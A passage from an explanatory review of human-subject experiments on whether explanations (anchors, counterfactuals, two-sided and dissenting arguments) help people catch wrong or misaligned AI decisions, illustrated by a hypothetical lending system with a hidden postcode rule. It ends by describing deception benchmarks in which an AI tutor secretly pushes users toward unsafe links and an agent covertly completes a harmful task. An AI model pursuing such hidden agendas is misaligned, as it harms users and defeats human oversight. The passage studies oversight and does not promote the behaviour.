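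However, predicting a model's decision is different from judging whether the decision is right. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested the latter with the same tool. Its 300 participants read descriptions of real people and judged either whether someone had a high income or whether a criminal defendant had reoffended. One third worked alone, one third saw an AI prediction, and one third saw the prediction with a rule from Anchors. Everyone answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

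People judging income became more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction, but adding a rule did not significantly improve their accuracy further. For reoffending, neither the prediction nor the rule made a significant difference. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to recognise its mistakes, but the rules did not significantly improve that ability. Of the 200 people who had the AI's help, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those had seen no rules. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that comparing only the people who saw both the prediction and a rule with those who worked alone would have made the rules look helpful, when the benefit came from the prediction.

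The definition of a sufficient reason helps explain this result. The conditions in a rule always match the information given to the system, so if a rule begins "no previous convictions", the defendant's description will show none. Participants had only the information that the AI had used, so they could check every condition and find nothing wrong, even when the prediction was false. An officer with independent records could catch an error such as the misread digit in Jane's pension. Sufficient reasons should therefore be more useful for catching errors in the facts given to a system than for catching errors in the conclusions it draws from them.

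Sufficient reasons can sometimes expose a bad rule as well. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a system that was asked what animal was in a picture and correctly answered "dog". The anchor for this answer was the single word "What", because the system would have answered "dog" to almost any question beginning with that word, including one about the floor. Another model predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested, and one of its rules included being black and male. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair. In both examples, a few words were enough to reveal a serious flaw, but the researchers chose these cases as illustrations and did not measure how often overseers would notice such flaws.

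Rules also tend to grow longer in borderline cases. The model gave one man in the income data a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his details would have altered the decision. His anchor contained nine of the twelve facts about him. If a model is also wrong most often in borderline cases, its sufficient reasons will be hardest to use when the overseer most needs them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more informative in these cases, although readers might still apply them too widely.

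### How short is too short?

People may still find a minimal explanation, or even the smallest one, hard to understand. In a pilot study in *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019), people were asked to mark the parts of a picture that made them choose a label. They often circled several areas and explained that the combination or arrangement had mattered. An anchor that only lists which parts must be present leaves out these relationships.

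Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested length more directly in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*. They trained a model to classify film reviews using only an excerpt, and controlled how much of the review the excerpt contained. They then showed 110 people the excerpts, with the remaining words hidden, and asked whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, they also showed people randomly chosen words from the same reviews. The study used 100 reviews and five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text.

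At the shortest length, people were right 61% of the time with the model's excerpts and 63% with random words. Longer excerpts did better than random text, and the improvement began to level off when people could see about 40% of the review. When people saw half the review, they recognised 78% of the negative reviews from the model's excerpts but only 63% from random words. They recognised 84% of the positive reviews either way. Shen and colleagues argue that researchers who build such models may be cutting too much, because they often aim for excerpts of 10% to 30%.

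These results measure how well an excerpt represents a review, which isn't quite what an overseer needs to know. Shen and colleagues describe a model that correctly classified a review as positive using the phrase "life-affirming", although the phrase didn't reflect the reviewer's own opinion. That excerpt summarizes the review poorly, but it could be very useful evidence about the model because it suggests that the model was right by luck. The study couldn't show whether people would notice such flaws, because it included only correctly classified reviews and never asked anyone to look for errors.

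In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) did ask people to look for errors. Twenty-four professionals judged whether a language model's answers to 15 questions from a well-known test of critical thinking were correct. Each answer contained step-by-step reasoning followed by a yes-or-no conclusion, and the researchers had made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and the values of d′ calculated from them.

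| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 24.5% (13–42) | 54.2% (36–71) | 30.7% (17–49) |
| Accepted a right answer | 71.5% (53–85) | 81.1% (72–88) | 79.5% (54–93) |
| d′ | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

When answers were short, people were no better than chance at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. They did much better with medium-length answers, but this advantage mostly disappeared with long ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium length would work best, perhaps because it gives readers enough to examine without overwhelming them.

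This is weak evidence for an ideal length. There were only seven wrong answers, so each of the three lengths had just two or three, and the medium-length errors may just have been easier to spot. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The researchers also didn't write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, which would have been a stronger test.

The researchers created the errors by changing only the conclusion, so a careful reader could catch them by noticing that it didn't match the reasoning. Some participants did, and one remarked that there was "a switch at the end". Even with this clue, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers of medium length and more than two thirds of the others. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, the reasoning may well support the wrong conclusion, and then there would be no mismatch to find.

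### Leaving part of the reasoning to the reader

Designers can also keep an explanation short so that readers have to think through the rest themselves. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested such partial explanations in two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, and found that they reduced overreliance. The forcing designs of Buçinca and colleagues had a similar aim, but they made people wait or decide before seeing the AI's suggestion.

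A minimal sufficient reason also leaves out facts, but only those the decision didn't need, so the reader has nothing to add. A partial explanation of Ruth's approval might mention her high income but not her low debt, and the reader would have to work out what else was needed.

An explanation that leaves out a step can help the reader catch a wrong decision, because the reader may work out that step correctly. Suppose the AI refuses Jane a loan and explains that her pension doesn't cover the repayments. The loan officer can accept this without checking it. If the AI only directs the officer to compare the pension with the repayments, the officer has to work out the answer independently and could find that the pension does cover them.

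A misaligned decision is harder to detect, because the officer may fill the gap in the explanation with the rule the bank intended. An officer who reads that Ruth has a high income will probably look up her debt, see that it is low, and conclude that the system worked properly. If the explanation of Colin's refusal mentions his low income but leaves out his postcode, the officer won't even notice a gap, since a low income would be enough for a refusal under the bank's own policy. The designer would have to show the postcode and leave out the income to make the officer suspicious, but would need to know about the bad rule already to do that. No experiment described here has tested partial explanations of misaligned decisions.

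Most explanations omit too much to list in practice, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) adds that letting people explore a model themselves doesn't ensure they understand it. A deliberate omission is easier to handle because the designer knows where it is and can mark it.

Partial explanations also depend on readers being able and willing to work out the rest. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that participants engaged with the task when they felt able to reason for themselves, but otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions. This fits the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. It also means that leaving a gap in the explanation may not protect people on the hardest cases, where they are least able to fill it. Zhang's moderators may be an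 example, since they spent extra seconds on one-word explanations without becoming more accurate.

Most experiments of this kind last a single session, so nobody yet knows whether the benefits persist over months of use. De Jong warns that people may get used to prompts for reflection and start responding to them without thinking, as computer users do with repeated security warnings. A bank that judges its officers by how many files they finish would also give them a strong reason to stop filling in the gaps.

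## Does it help to know what would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision. It might help an overseer because it draws attention to the outcome the system didn't choose. Suppose the bank's system refuses Jane a loan, and the explanation is that it would have approved her if her pension had been 1% higher. A loan officer may well wonder whether 1% should matter so much.

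Most of the evidence below concerns wrong decisions or doesn't test error detection. One experiment comes closer to misalignment because it tested whether people could find a flaw that didn't show in the system's results.

### How software finds a counterfactual

The usual method is to search for a case x′ that is as close as possible to the original case x but receives a different decision:

minimise distance(x, x′), where f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ is feasible.

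The distance may be the number of facts that change, or the total size of the changes. If the system outputs a number, such as a price, the designer sets a threshold that the new output must cross. The feasibility condition rules out impossible cases and any changes the designer doesn't want to suggest.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (*Features of Explainability*, 2022) used a simple version of this search for an app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Their procedure changed one fact at a time, in steps of one unit of alcohol, 15 kilograms of body weight or 15 minutes of drinking time, until the result changed. If John was over the limit after four units but under it after three, the explanation was that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units. If changing the chosen fact never changed the result, the procedure moved on to another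 case.

Counterfactuals are closely related to necessary reasons, and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that researchers sometimes use one name for both. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that nearly all existing tools supply new values for the facts, as a counterfactual does, instead of only listing which facts must change. It also defines a stricter kind of necessary reason, in which every possible change to the listed facts reverses the decision. One short statement of this kind covers many changes, while a counterfactual covers only one. However, some decisions have no such reason, whereas a counterfactual exists if the system ever gives a different decision, unless the feasibility condition rules out every candidate.

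That condition can hide a bad rule. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, generated counterfactuals for house prices and, to keep them realistic, didn't let the software change three of the facts, including the postcode. Restrictions like this make sense for customers, because Jane can't act on advice to be younger. But if the system refused Jane because of her age, a restriction on changing age would keep that reason out of every counterfactual the loan officer saw. A tool for overseers should therefore be able to change facts that are outside the applicant's control.

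Software that couldn't change postcodes would always report that Colin, the low earner with an ordinary postcode, would have got the loan if he had a high income. It would find no counterfactual for Ruth, whose favoured postcode guarantees her approval, because no change to her income or debt could reverse the decision. An officer who learned that the search had failed would have good reason to ask what other factor had decided her case.

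### Therapists and wrong AI scores

Therapists assess how well stroke patients perform simple movements, such as lifting a cup to the mouth. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople (all students) to assess videos of this exercise with help from a neural network. Each person made eight decisions with each of two versions of the system.

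Both versions showed the AI's score and a feature attribution, a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three measurements that had counted most. The second version added counterfactuals in words, such as how far two measurements of the shoulder and elbow would have to fall for the AI to change its score from full to limited range of motion. With both versions, people made their own assessment first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The researchers chose the eight cases so that the AI was right in three and wrong in five.

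The table shows how the results changed when people also had counterfactuals.

| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong AI score | 11 fewer, out of 35 | 28 fewer, out of 50 |
| Rejected a right AI score | 6 more, out of 21 | 4 more, out of 30 |
| Right decisions overall | 5 more, out of 56 | 24 more, out of 80 |
| Average time per decision | 70 seconds, up from 49 | 80 seconds, up from 63 |

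Lee and Chew report the first two rows as shares of all decisions (56 by therapists and 80 by laypeople), which understates the changes. When the AI was wrong, overreliance fell by 31 percentage points among therapists and 56 among laypeople. The paper's headline figure, a 21% reduction in overreliance, is the overall gain in right decisions (29 out of 136).

The therapists' improvement seems to come mostly from general suspicion. They rejected 31 percentage points more of the wrong scores, but also 29 points more of the right ones. Because the AI was wrong more often than it was right, rejecting more of everything would have raised their accuracy. If they reacted the same way to an AI that was right 80% of the time, their accuracy would fall by about 17 points. When an AI is fairly accurate, needless rejections can easily outnumber useful ones. In the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues,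 where the AI was right 75% of the time, people overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

The laypeople seem to have become more discriminating, since their rejection rate rose by 56 points for wrong scores and only 13 points for right ones. However, the improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest. Lee and Chew also compared the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of people's assessments before and after they saw the AI. When the AI was wrong, the laypeople's F1 score fell by 18.0 points with feature attribution alone and by 14.0 points with counterfactuals added. The therapists' score fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points, respectively.

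A difference of four points is hard to reconcile with 28 fewer mistakes in 50 decisions. F1 isn't a simple count of mistakes, so the two measures needn't match exactly. But people using the counterfactual version may already have been making better assessments before they saw the AI's score, in which case less of the improvement came from the explanations.

Even if the improvement was real, the content of the counterfactuals may not have caused it. People saw them in addition to the feature attribution, so they had more to read and spent about 18 seconds longer on each decision. Any extra text might have slowed them down and made them more careful. To find out, researchers would need a third version with an equal amount of other information. In both versions, people also had to commit to an assessment before seeing the AI's. This can itself reduce overreliance, so the effect might differ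 for an officer who sees the AI's decision first.

Whichever version they used, people mostly did worse after seeing the AI's score than they had alone, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong five times out of eight. Across the full set of videos, the network's F1 scores were 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for spotting unnecessary movements, so the experiment contained far more errors than a therapist would normally see.

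Participants rated the version without counterfactuals as more useful, less frustrating and less effort to use. They also trusted it more, rating their trust at 74 out of 100, compared with 45 for the version with counterfactuals. When asked which they preferred, eight chose each version and one was neutral. Lee and Chew point out that the lower trust rating was closer to the AI's true accuracy of 37.5%. But when an AI is this unreliable, general suspicion would also bring people's trust closer to its accuracy.

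### Learning to predict the system

Some experiments test whether counterfactuals teach people how a system behaves. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) separates this purpose from helping people decide when to rely on an AI, and uses Warren's drink-driving experiment as an example of teaching.

In that experiment, 127 people read 40 descriptions of drinkers and predicted whether the app would judge each drinker over the limit. After each prediction, they saw the app's answer. One group also saw a counterfactual, and another saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A third group saw only the answer. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without seeing answers or explanations.

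Across both parts, people were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. Only the difference between counterfactuals and neither was statistically significant. People given counterfactuals were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the app more than people given causal explanations, even though the two had similar effects on their predictions.

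Warren and colleagues measured understanding, satisfaction and trust, but not error detection. The app was always right by the researchers' formula, so participants had no mistakes to catch. A loan officer might learn to predict that a lending system will refuse older applicants without considering whether those refusals are justified.

Follow-up experiments with a similar app did include wrong decisions. The researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so the app might classify someone as under the limit because they had drunk on an empty stomach. Other participants saw the same figures in an app that assessed whether chemicals were safe to handle, a subject they knew little about. When participants predicted the app's decisions in new cases, their predictions matched its faulty logic 42% of the time for alcohol and 52% for chemicals. People who saw the alcohol version also found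 the explanations less helpful. They seem to have noticed that the app made no sense and used their own knowledge instead. It made no significant difference whether the explanations were counterfactual or causal, so the protection came from knowing something about the subject.

When the app was correct, counterfactuals were better than causal explanations at improving people's decisions about whether they themselves would drive, but no better at helping them predict the app's decisions about others. The experimenters counted a decision as accurate if it agreed with the app, so this result doesn't show that counterfactuals help people disagree with an app when they should.

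### Comparisons with other explanations

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared counterfactuals with six other types of explanation, including decision trees, similar past cases and probability scores. The 286 participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them, such as what a person would probably prefer. A simulated AI suggested an answer to each question, and was wrong on five of the 14 questions in the main part of the experiment. The counterfactual explanation gave the AI's second choice and described how the story would have to change for the AI to choose that answer instead.

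Participants then completed a questionnaire about how well they had understood the AI's suggestions and could use its explanations. Counterfactuals had the highest average score, 177 out of 210, compared with 158 for no explanation and 145 for probability scores. But no type of explanation significantly changed how accurate people were, or how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. Silva's team measured reliance and accuracy as well as opinion, so their experiment is more relevant to oversight than Warren's. With only about 36 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate effect.

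The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and when the AI was wrong, they wrote an explanation that supported its answer. They also presented each suggestion as coming from a different AI, so people could not learn one system's weaknesses. A loan officer who works with the same system for months might learn more from its counterfactuals.

A single counterfactual may also contain too little information to be useful. Röber's team tested an alternative that gives a range for each changed fact instead of a single value. An ordinary counterfactual might be that the AI would have valued a house at €50,000 less if it had 90 square metres of living space. An interval counterfactual might be that the AI would have valued it at €50,000 less if it had anywhere between 85 and 95 square metres.

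In the experiment, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with help from an AI. Some saw no explanation, and others saw a feature attribution, an ordinary counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. People who saw interval counterfactuals estimated prices more accurately than those who saw no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy. The three groups with explanations didn't differ significantly from each other, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior. No kind of explanation made people better at predicting the AI's estimates.

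In the last part, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate each price or do it themselves. People in the interval group chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations, but only when they could see all ten facts about a house. When the researchers hid three of the facts, both groups tended to choose the AI and did not differ significantly. Intervals therefore increased reliance on the AI when people had the most information to judge for themselves.

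That extra reliance may have been sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the experiment didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so it couldn't show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. It also measured only understanding and reliance, so it doesn't show whether intervals would help an overseer catch a wrong decision.

### Finding a flaw that doesn't affect the score

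Counterfactuals may be more useful for finding out what a system pays attention to. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained two AI systems to play the video game Space Invaders. They hid part of the screen from one, so it couldn't see its own ship. Both had nearly the same average score, so the scores alone didn't reveal which one had the flaw.

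Sixty people watched a video of each system playing, then said which one they thought was faulty and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, they saw ten moments from each system's game, each paired with an altered screen on which the system would have made a different move. Highlights marked what had changed. They then answered the same questions again.

Half the participants saw screens that a neural network had generated by making small changes to the original. The other half saw real screens. The software chose these from 25 million recorded screens by finding the closest match on which the system made a different move.

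| | Generated screens | Closest recorded screens |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the faulty system before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Identified the faulty system afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Also identified what it couldn't see | 60% | 17% |

People did much better with generated screens and may have done worse with recorded ones, although that drop could be due to chance. Olson and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the altered screens were to the originals. In the generated screens for the faulty system, its ship never moved, and people could notice this over ten examples. Even the closest recorded screen often differed from the original in many ways, sometimes including the ship's position, which obscured the flaw. This fits Lipton's theory that a comparison is most informative when the two cases match in everything except the cause.

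The task was easier than real oversight because participants knew that one of the two systems was faulty and chose the flaw from a list of four. They also saw a chart of their own earlier answers about what each system seemed to notice, and some said the chart had influenced their final choice. The researchers had also adjusted the image generator for the faulty system to make the changes easier to see. The faulty system was still trying to win the game, but with incomplete information, so its aim was not misaligned.

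*ACTER* (2024) tested explanations of how an AI driver could have avoided a crash by acting differently beforehand. People without expertise found these explanations more useful and detailed than ones that didn't suggest different actions, but the explanations didn't make them any better at diagnosing and correcting the AI's failures.

Olson's experiment does suggest a way to use counterfactuals at the bank. A single counterfactual for Colin may mention only his income. But if the officer collected counterfactuals for many refusals, and the software could change any fact, the postcode would probably appear in some of them. An officer who kept seeing it could discover the rule without having suspected it.

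## Does it help to see the case for and against?

Most of the explanations described so far support the system's decision. A two-sided explanation adds an argument against it. If the bank's system refuses Jane a loan, the loan officer might read that her pension barely covers the repayments, but also that she has always been careful with money. An officer who saw only the first argument would have to think of the second without help.

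Miller, whose survey of explanation came up earlier, has proposed that AI systems stop recommending decisions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes this approach, called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against a decision and leaves the judgement to the person. It also warns that this approach takes more mental effort, and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

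Showing people the case for and against a decision could cause two problems. When an AI is usually right, the argument against its decision usually supports a mistake, and presenting both arguments equally may give that mistake too much weight. A second argument might also make people more suspicious of every decision, so that they catch more bad decisions only because they reject more decisions overall. Most of the experiments below concern wrong decisions, but one also asked people to judge whether an AI was deceiving someone, which is much closer to misalignment.

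### Fact-checking with one argument or two

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, and belonged to one of five groups of 16:

- The first group saw only the claims.
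- The second also saw ten passages that a search tool had retrieved from Wikipedia.
- The third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation based on the same passages.
- The fourth saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, but no verdict.
- The fifth saw the passages as well as the verdict and its explanation.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong. To calculate d′, we can count any answer that differed from ChatGPT's verdict as a rejection, even in the groups that never saw the verdict.

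| Shown with the claim | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

With the second argument, overreliance fell from 65% to 44%, but underreliance rose from 13% to 27%. Both changes were statistically significant. People became more willing to disagree with ChatGPT, but their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, hardly changed. The groups were small, though, and each d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

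Suppose an overseer reacted in the same way to 100 decisions, of which 22 were wrong. With one-sided explanations, the overseer would catch about 8 of the wrong decisions and needlessly reject about 10 of the right ones. With two-sided explanations, the overseer would catch about 12 and needlessly reject about 21. Measured by correct answers alone, two-sided explanations would do better only if the AI was right less than 60% of the time.

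A bank might still accept that trade-off. But if it only wants a lower threshold for rejecting decisions, it may not need a second argument, because it could tell officers to send more cases for review.

Showing the case for and against may also affect how much people rely on the AI because it hides the AI's verdict. Si and colleagues gave one group a second argument but didn't tell them which one ChatGPT favoured. People who saw a single explanation could adopt its answer, which was usually right. Some of the rise in underreliance may therefore come from the missing verdict rather than the extra argument.

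The participants' accounts show why the second argument didn't help them more. The most common method, mentioned in 42% of the accounts, was to pick the more convincing side. This fails when a language model can argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument against it correctly put him fifth, but the argument in favour repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. The two texts don't show which ranking is correct, and some participants chose the wrong one.

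In another 27% of the accounts, people had noticed that both arguments pointed to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, or gave evidence against it. These failures helped people by revealing which side was weak. Models that are better at arguing would probably fail this way less often, which might make two-sided explanations less useful.

People judged claims no more accurately with the two-sided explanations than with the retrieved passages, although the passages took longer to read. They spent about two and a half minutes on each claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation. Si and colleagues compare their two-sided display to a single-round debate. The next section covers a Google DeepMind experiment that also tested a form of debate.

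### A second model that disagrees

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, kept the AI's prediction on screen and added an opposing argument from a different model. They compare the overseer to a judge who should hear both sides before ruling. In their experiment, 178 people read 20 hotel reviews and decided which were genuine and which were fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The AI was wrong about eight of the 20.

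All four groups saw the AI's prediction. The first saw nothing else, and the second also saw highlights on the words that supported the prediction. The third saw the same highlights, then was told that another model had predicted the opposite and saw highlights on the words that supported the opposite prediction. The fourth saw a single model's evidence in two colours, one for words that suggested a genuine review and one for words that suggested a fake.

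People who saw the dissenting model followed the AI's wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only the supporting highlights. They also followed them less often than the group that saw evidence on both sides in two colours. It therefore seems to matter that another model had reached a different conclusion, not just that people saw the opposing evidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

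Overall accuracy stayed the same while overreliance fell, which implies that people also rejected more right predictions. With twelve right predictions and eight wrong ones, accuracy stays the same only if underreliance rises by two percentage points for every three that overreliance falls. Reingold and colleagues instead take the stable accuracy as a sign that people didn't just become more suspicious.

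The dissent appears to have cancelled the AI's influence, leaving people with their own judgement. The researchers later gave the same reviews to 45 people without any AI, and they were right 61% of the time. Their agreement with the AI's answers was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw the AI's prediction with supporting highlights, but with a dissenting model it was about the same as without any AI.

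Falling back on their own judgement did people no harm in this experiment because the AI was right about only 60% of the chosen reviews, roughly the same as unaided people. On the full collection of reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, while people in an earlier study reached at most 62%. If every prediction came with a dissenting argument, people who fell back on their own judgement would do much worse than the AI.

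A dissent is more useful if it appears only when something may be wrong. In the experiment, the researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so participants couldn't use the disagreement itself to decide which predictions to doubt. In ordinary use they could, and we can use a separate test in the paper to estimate how much they would learn from it.

In that test, the first model was wrong about 38 of 320 reviews, or 12%. A second model, trained in the ordinary way, disagreed with it about roughly 28 reviews and was right about 15 of them. When the models disagreed, the chance that the first was wrong rose from 12% to about 55%. An overseer who knew this would have good reason to study those 28 reviews closely. However, both models made the other 23 errors, so looking for disagreements would not have revealed them.

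Reingold and colleagues also developed ways to make the models disagree more often. When they trained the second model to differ from the first, it disagreed about 53 reviews but was right about only 14 of them, or roughly a quarter. They also retrained a model until it opposed the first one on a chosen review, which worked for most of the reviews they tried. This usually gives the overseer a second argument, but the disagreement is then little or no evidence that the first model is wrong.

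Participants gave the AI their lowest trust ratings when they saw a dissenting model, and many wrote that they distrusted its suggestions. A few said they followed whichever model highlighted more words. That is a poor way to weigh two arguments, and people in Si's experiment similarly chose the more thorough explanation.

### Arguing against the AI only when trust is high

A system could show the opposing argument when the person seems too ready to agree, instead of waiting for a second model to disagree. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms.

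Each person worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. Finally, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time in most experiments. In one version of the science task, it was right 64% of the time and its stated confidence was too high.

The researchers first confirmed that trust predicted mistakes. Doctors who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

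Srinivasan and Thomason then added counter-explanations, in which the AI stood by its answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. For example, after diagnosing laryngitis, it might add that the location of the pain could also suggest tonsillitis. One group saw a counter-explanation with every answer. Another saw one only after rating their trust at 9 or 10, and the third never saw any.

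When people's trust was high, the selective counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. The combined rate of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19% to 36%, which is the best evidence in these experiments that an opposing argument can do more than make people suspicious of all the AI's advice.

Showing a counter-explanation every time helped less. With the overconfident AI, people whose trust was high did worse this way than with no counter-explanations at all. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading the counter-explanations closely. A warning that the AI may be wrong also doesn't help people decide when to check if it appears every time.

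These results call for caution because the researchers pooled all the moments of high trust within each group, so people who often trusted the AI counted more heavily. The counter-explanations may also have changed who reached high trust and on which problems, which would make the groups harder to compare. Some of the benefit may come from the interruption itself. In a separate experiment, making people wait ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced their mistakes, even with no new argument.

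The approach also worked with a real language model on the science questions. This version added supporting explanations when trust was low and opposing ones when it was high. Overreliance at high trust was 42%, compared with 56% for people who received no explanations. The model had answered each question ten times, and people could see an opposing argument only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. The model was probably more likely to be wrong on the questions where its answers differed.

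To use this method, a bank would need to know how much each officer trusted the system at any moment. The participants rated their trust after every problem, and knew how well the AI was doing because they had just seen the correct answer. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of high trust. A bank would have even less data for such estimates, because its officers rarely learn the correct answer.

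### Comparing the AI's choice with a likely human choice

An explanation can also mention two options but argue for only one. Buçinca, who led the experiments with photographs of meals, and colleagues tested such explanations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 participants chose which of seven kinds of exercise was best for fictional people.

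One of these was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates, and an ordinary explanation listed every reason for that suggestion. The contrastive version began with the choice many people would make, resistance training, and explained only that pilates was better because it does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the likely human choice with a model trained on the answers of people who had done the task without help.

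Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. Adjusted for scores on the first five, accuracy on the last five was 47% for people who had seen contrastive explanations, 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations, and 32% for those who had never had an AI. When the contrastive explanations used a random exercise instead of the likely human choice, accuracy was 41%, but the difference between the two contrastive versions could be due to chance.

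The contrastive explanations taught people more about the task than the ordinary ones did, but didn't help them catch more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Their overall accuracy with the AI's help was also about the same, at 56% with the contrastive explanations and 58% with the ordinary ones.

The researchers' explanation is that when the AI suggested a wrong exercise, the alternative on the screen was also wrong, and usually worse, so comparing the two could only lead people to the AI's mistake. They want a test in which the alternative is better than the AI's suggestion. Even then, an explanation written to show why the AI's choice is superior would be a case against the right answer.

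Another group chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's suggestion was better than their own. Deciding first had reduced overreliance in earlier experiments, but this group followed the AI's wrong suggestions 59% of the time. The researchers suspect that a direct reply to someone's own choice is especially persuasive. A loan officer who correctly doubted a refusal might drop that doubt after reading a specific argument against it.

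Better skills might still help overseers in the long run, since people who know a subject well can notice more errors. The experiment didn't test this, and it measured learning only a few minutes after the lesson. The AI was also right far more often than the participants, who could learn from it because its advice was mostly good. A loan officer who learned from a system with a bad rule might learn that rule too.

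### Showing the two most likely answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, whose adoption rates appear in the first section, tested a version in which the AI doesn't have to argue against itself. The language model GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. The researchers selected the questions on which the model was least confident, from subjects such as science, long stories and logic puzzles.

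In another condition, called subtask delegation, the model broke each question into smaller ones and answered them. People had to answer any smaller question on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined the answers into a final one. The table shows how often the final answers were right on the 122 questions in the main analysis.

| | Unaided | Two likely answers | Subtask delegation |
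|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but only the gain on questions the AI got right was statistically significant. The 5.3-point gain on questions it got wrong may be real, since the second answer was sometimes correct, but it could also be due to chance. People who always accepted the AI's first answer would have been right 37.7% of the time, about as often as people who read both answers and decided for themselves.

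We can't calculate a clean d′ from these results because many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so someone could reject the AI's wrong answer and still answer incorrectly. But people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, so adding a second suggestion doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Bansal's team had found no significant gain in accuracy from explaining a second answer.

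The suggestions were most useful when they made an answer easier to check. A reader may miss an important detail in a long story, but can find it quickly once the AI suggests what to look for. On tedious problems, wrong suggestions did harm because people used them as a shortcut instead of working carefully.

### Judging whether an AI is deceptive

Some of the questions in this study concerned misaligned behaviour directly. People read a record of an AI assistant's work or conversation and answered whether its behaviour was suspicious. The records came from three existing tests:

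- In **Hidden Agenda**, a tutor secretly tries to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link.
- In **SHADE-Arena**, an AI agent carries out an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one.
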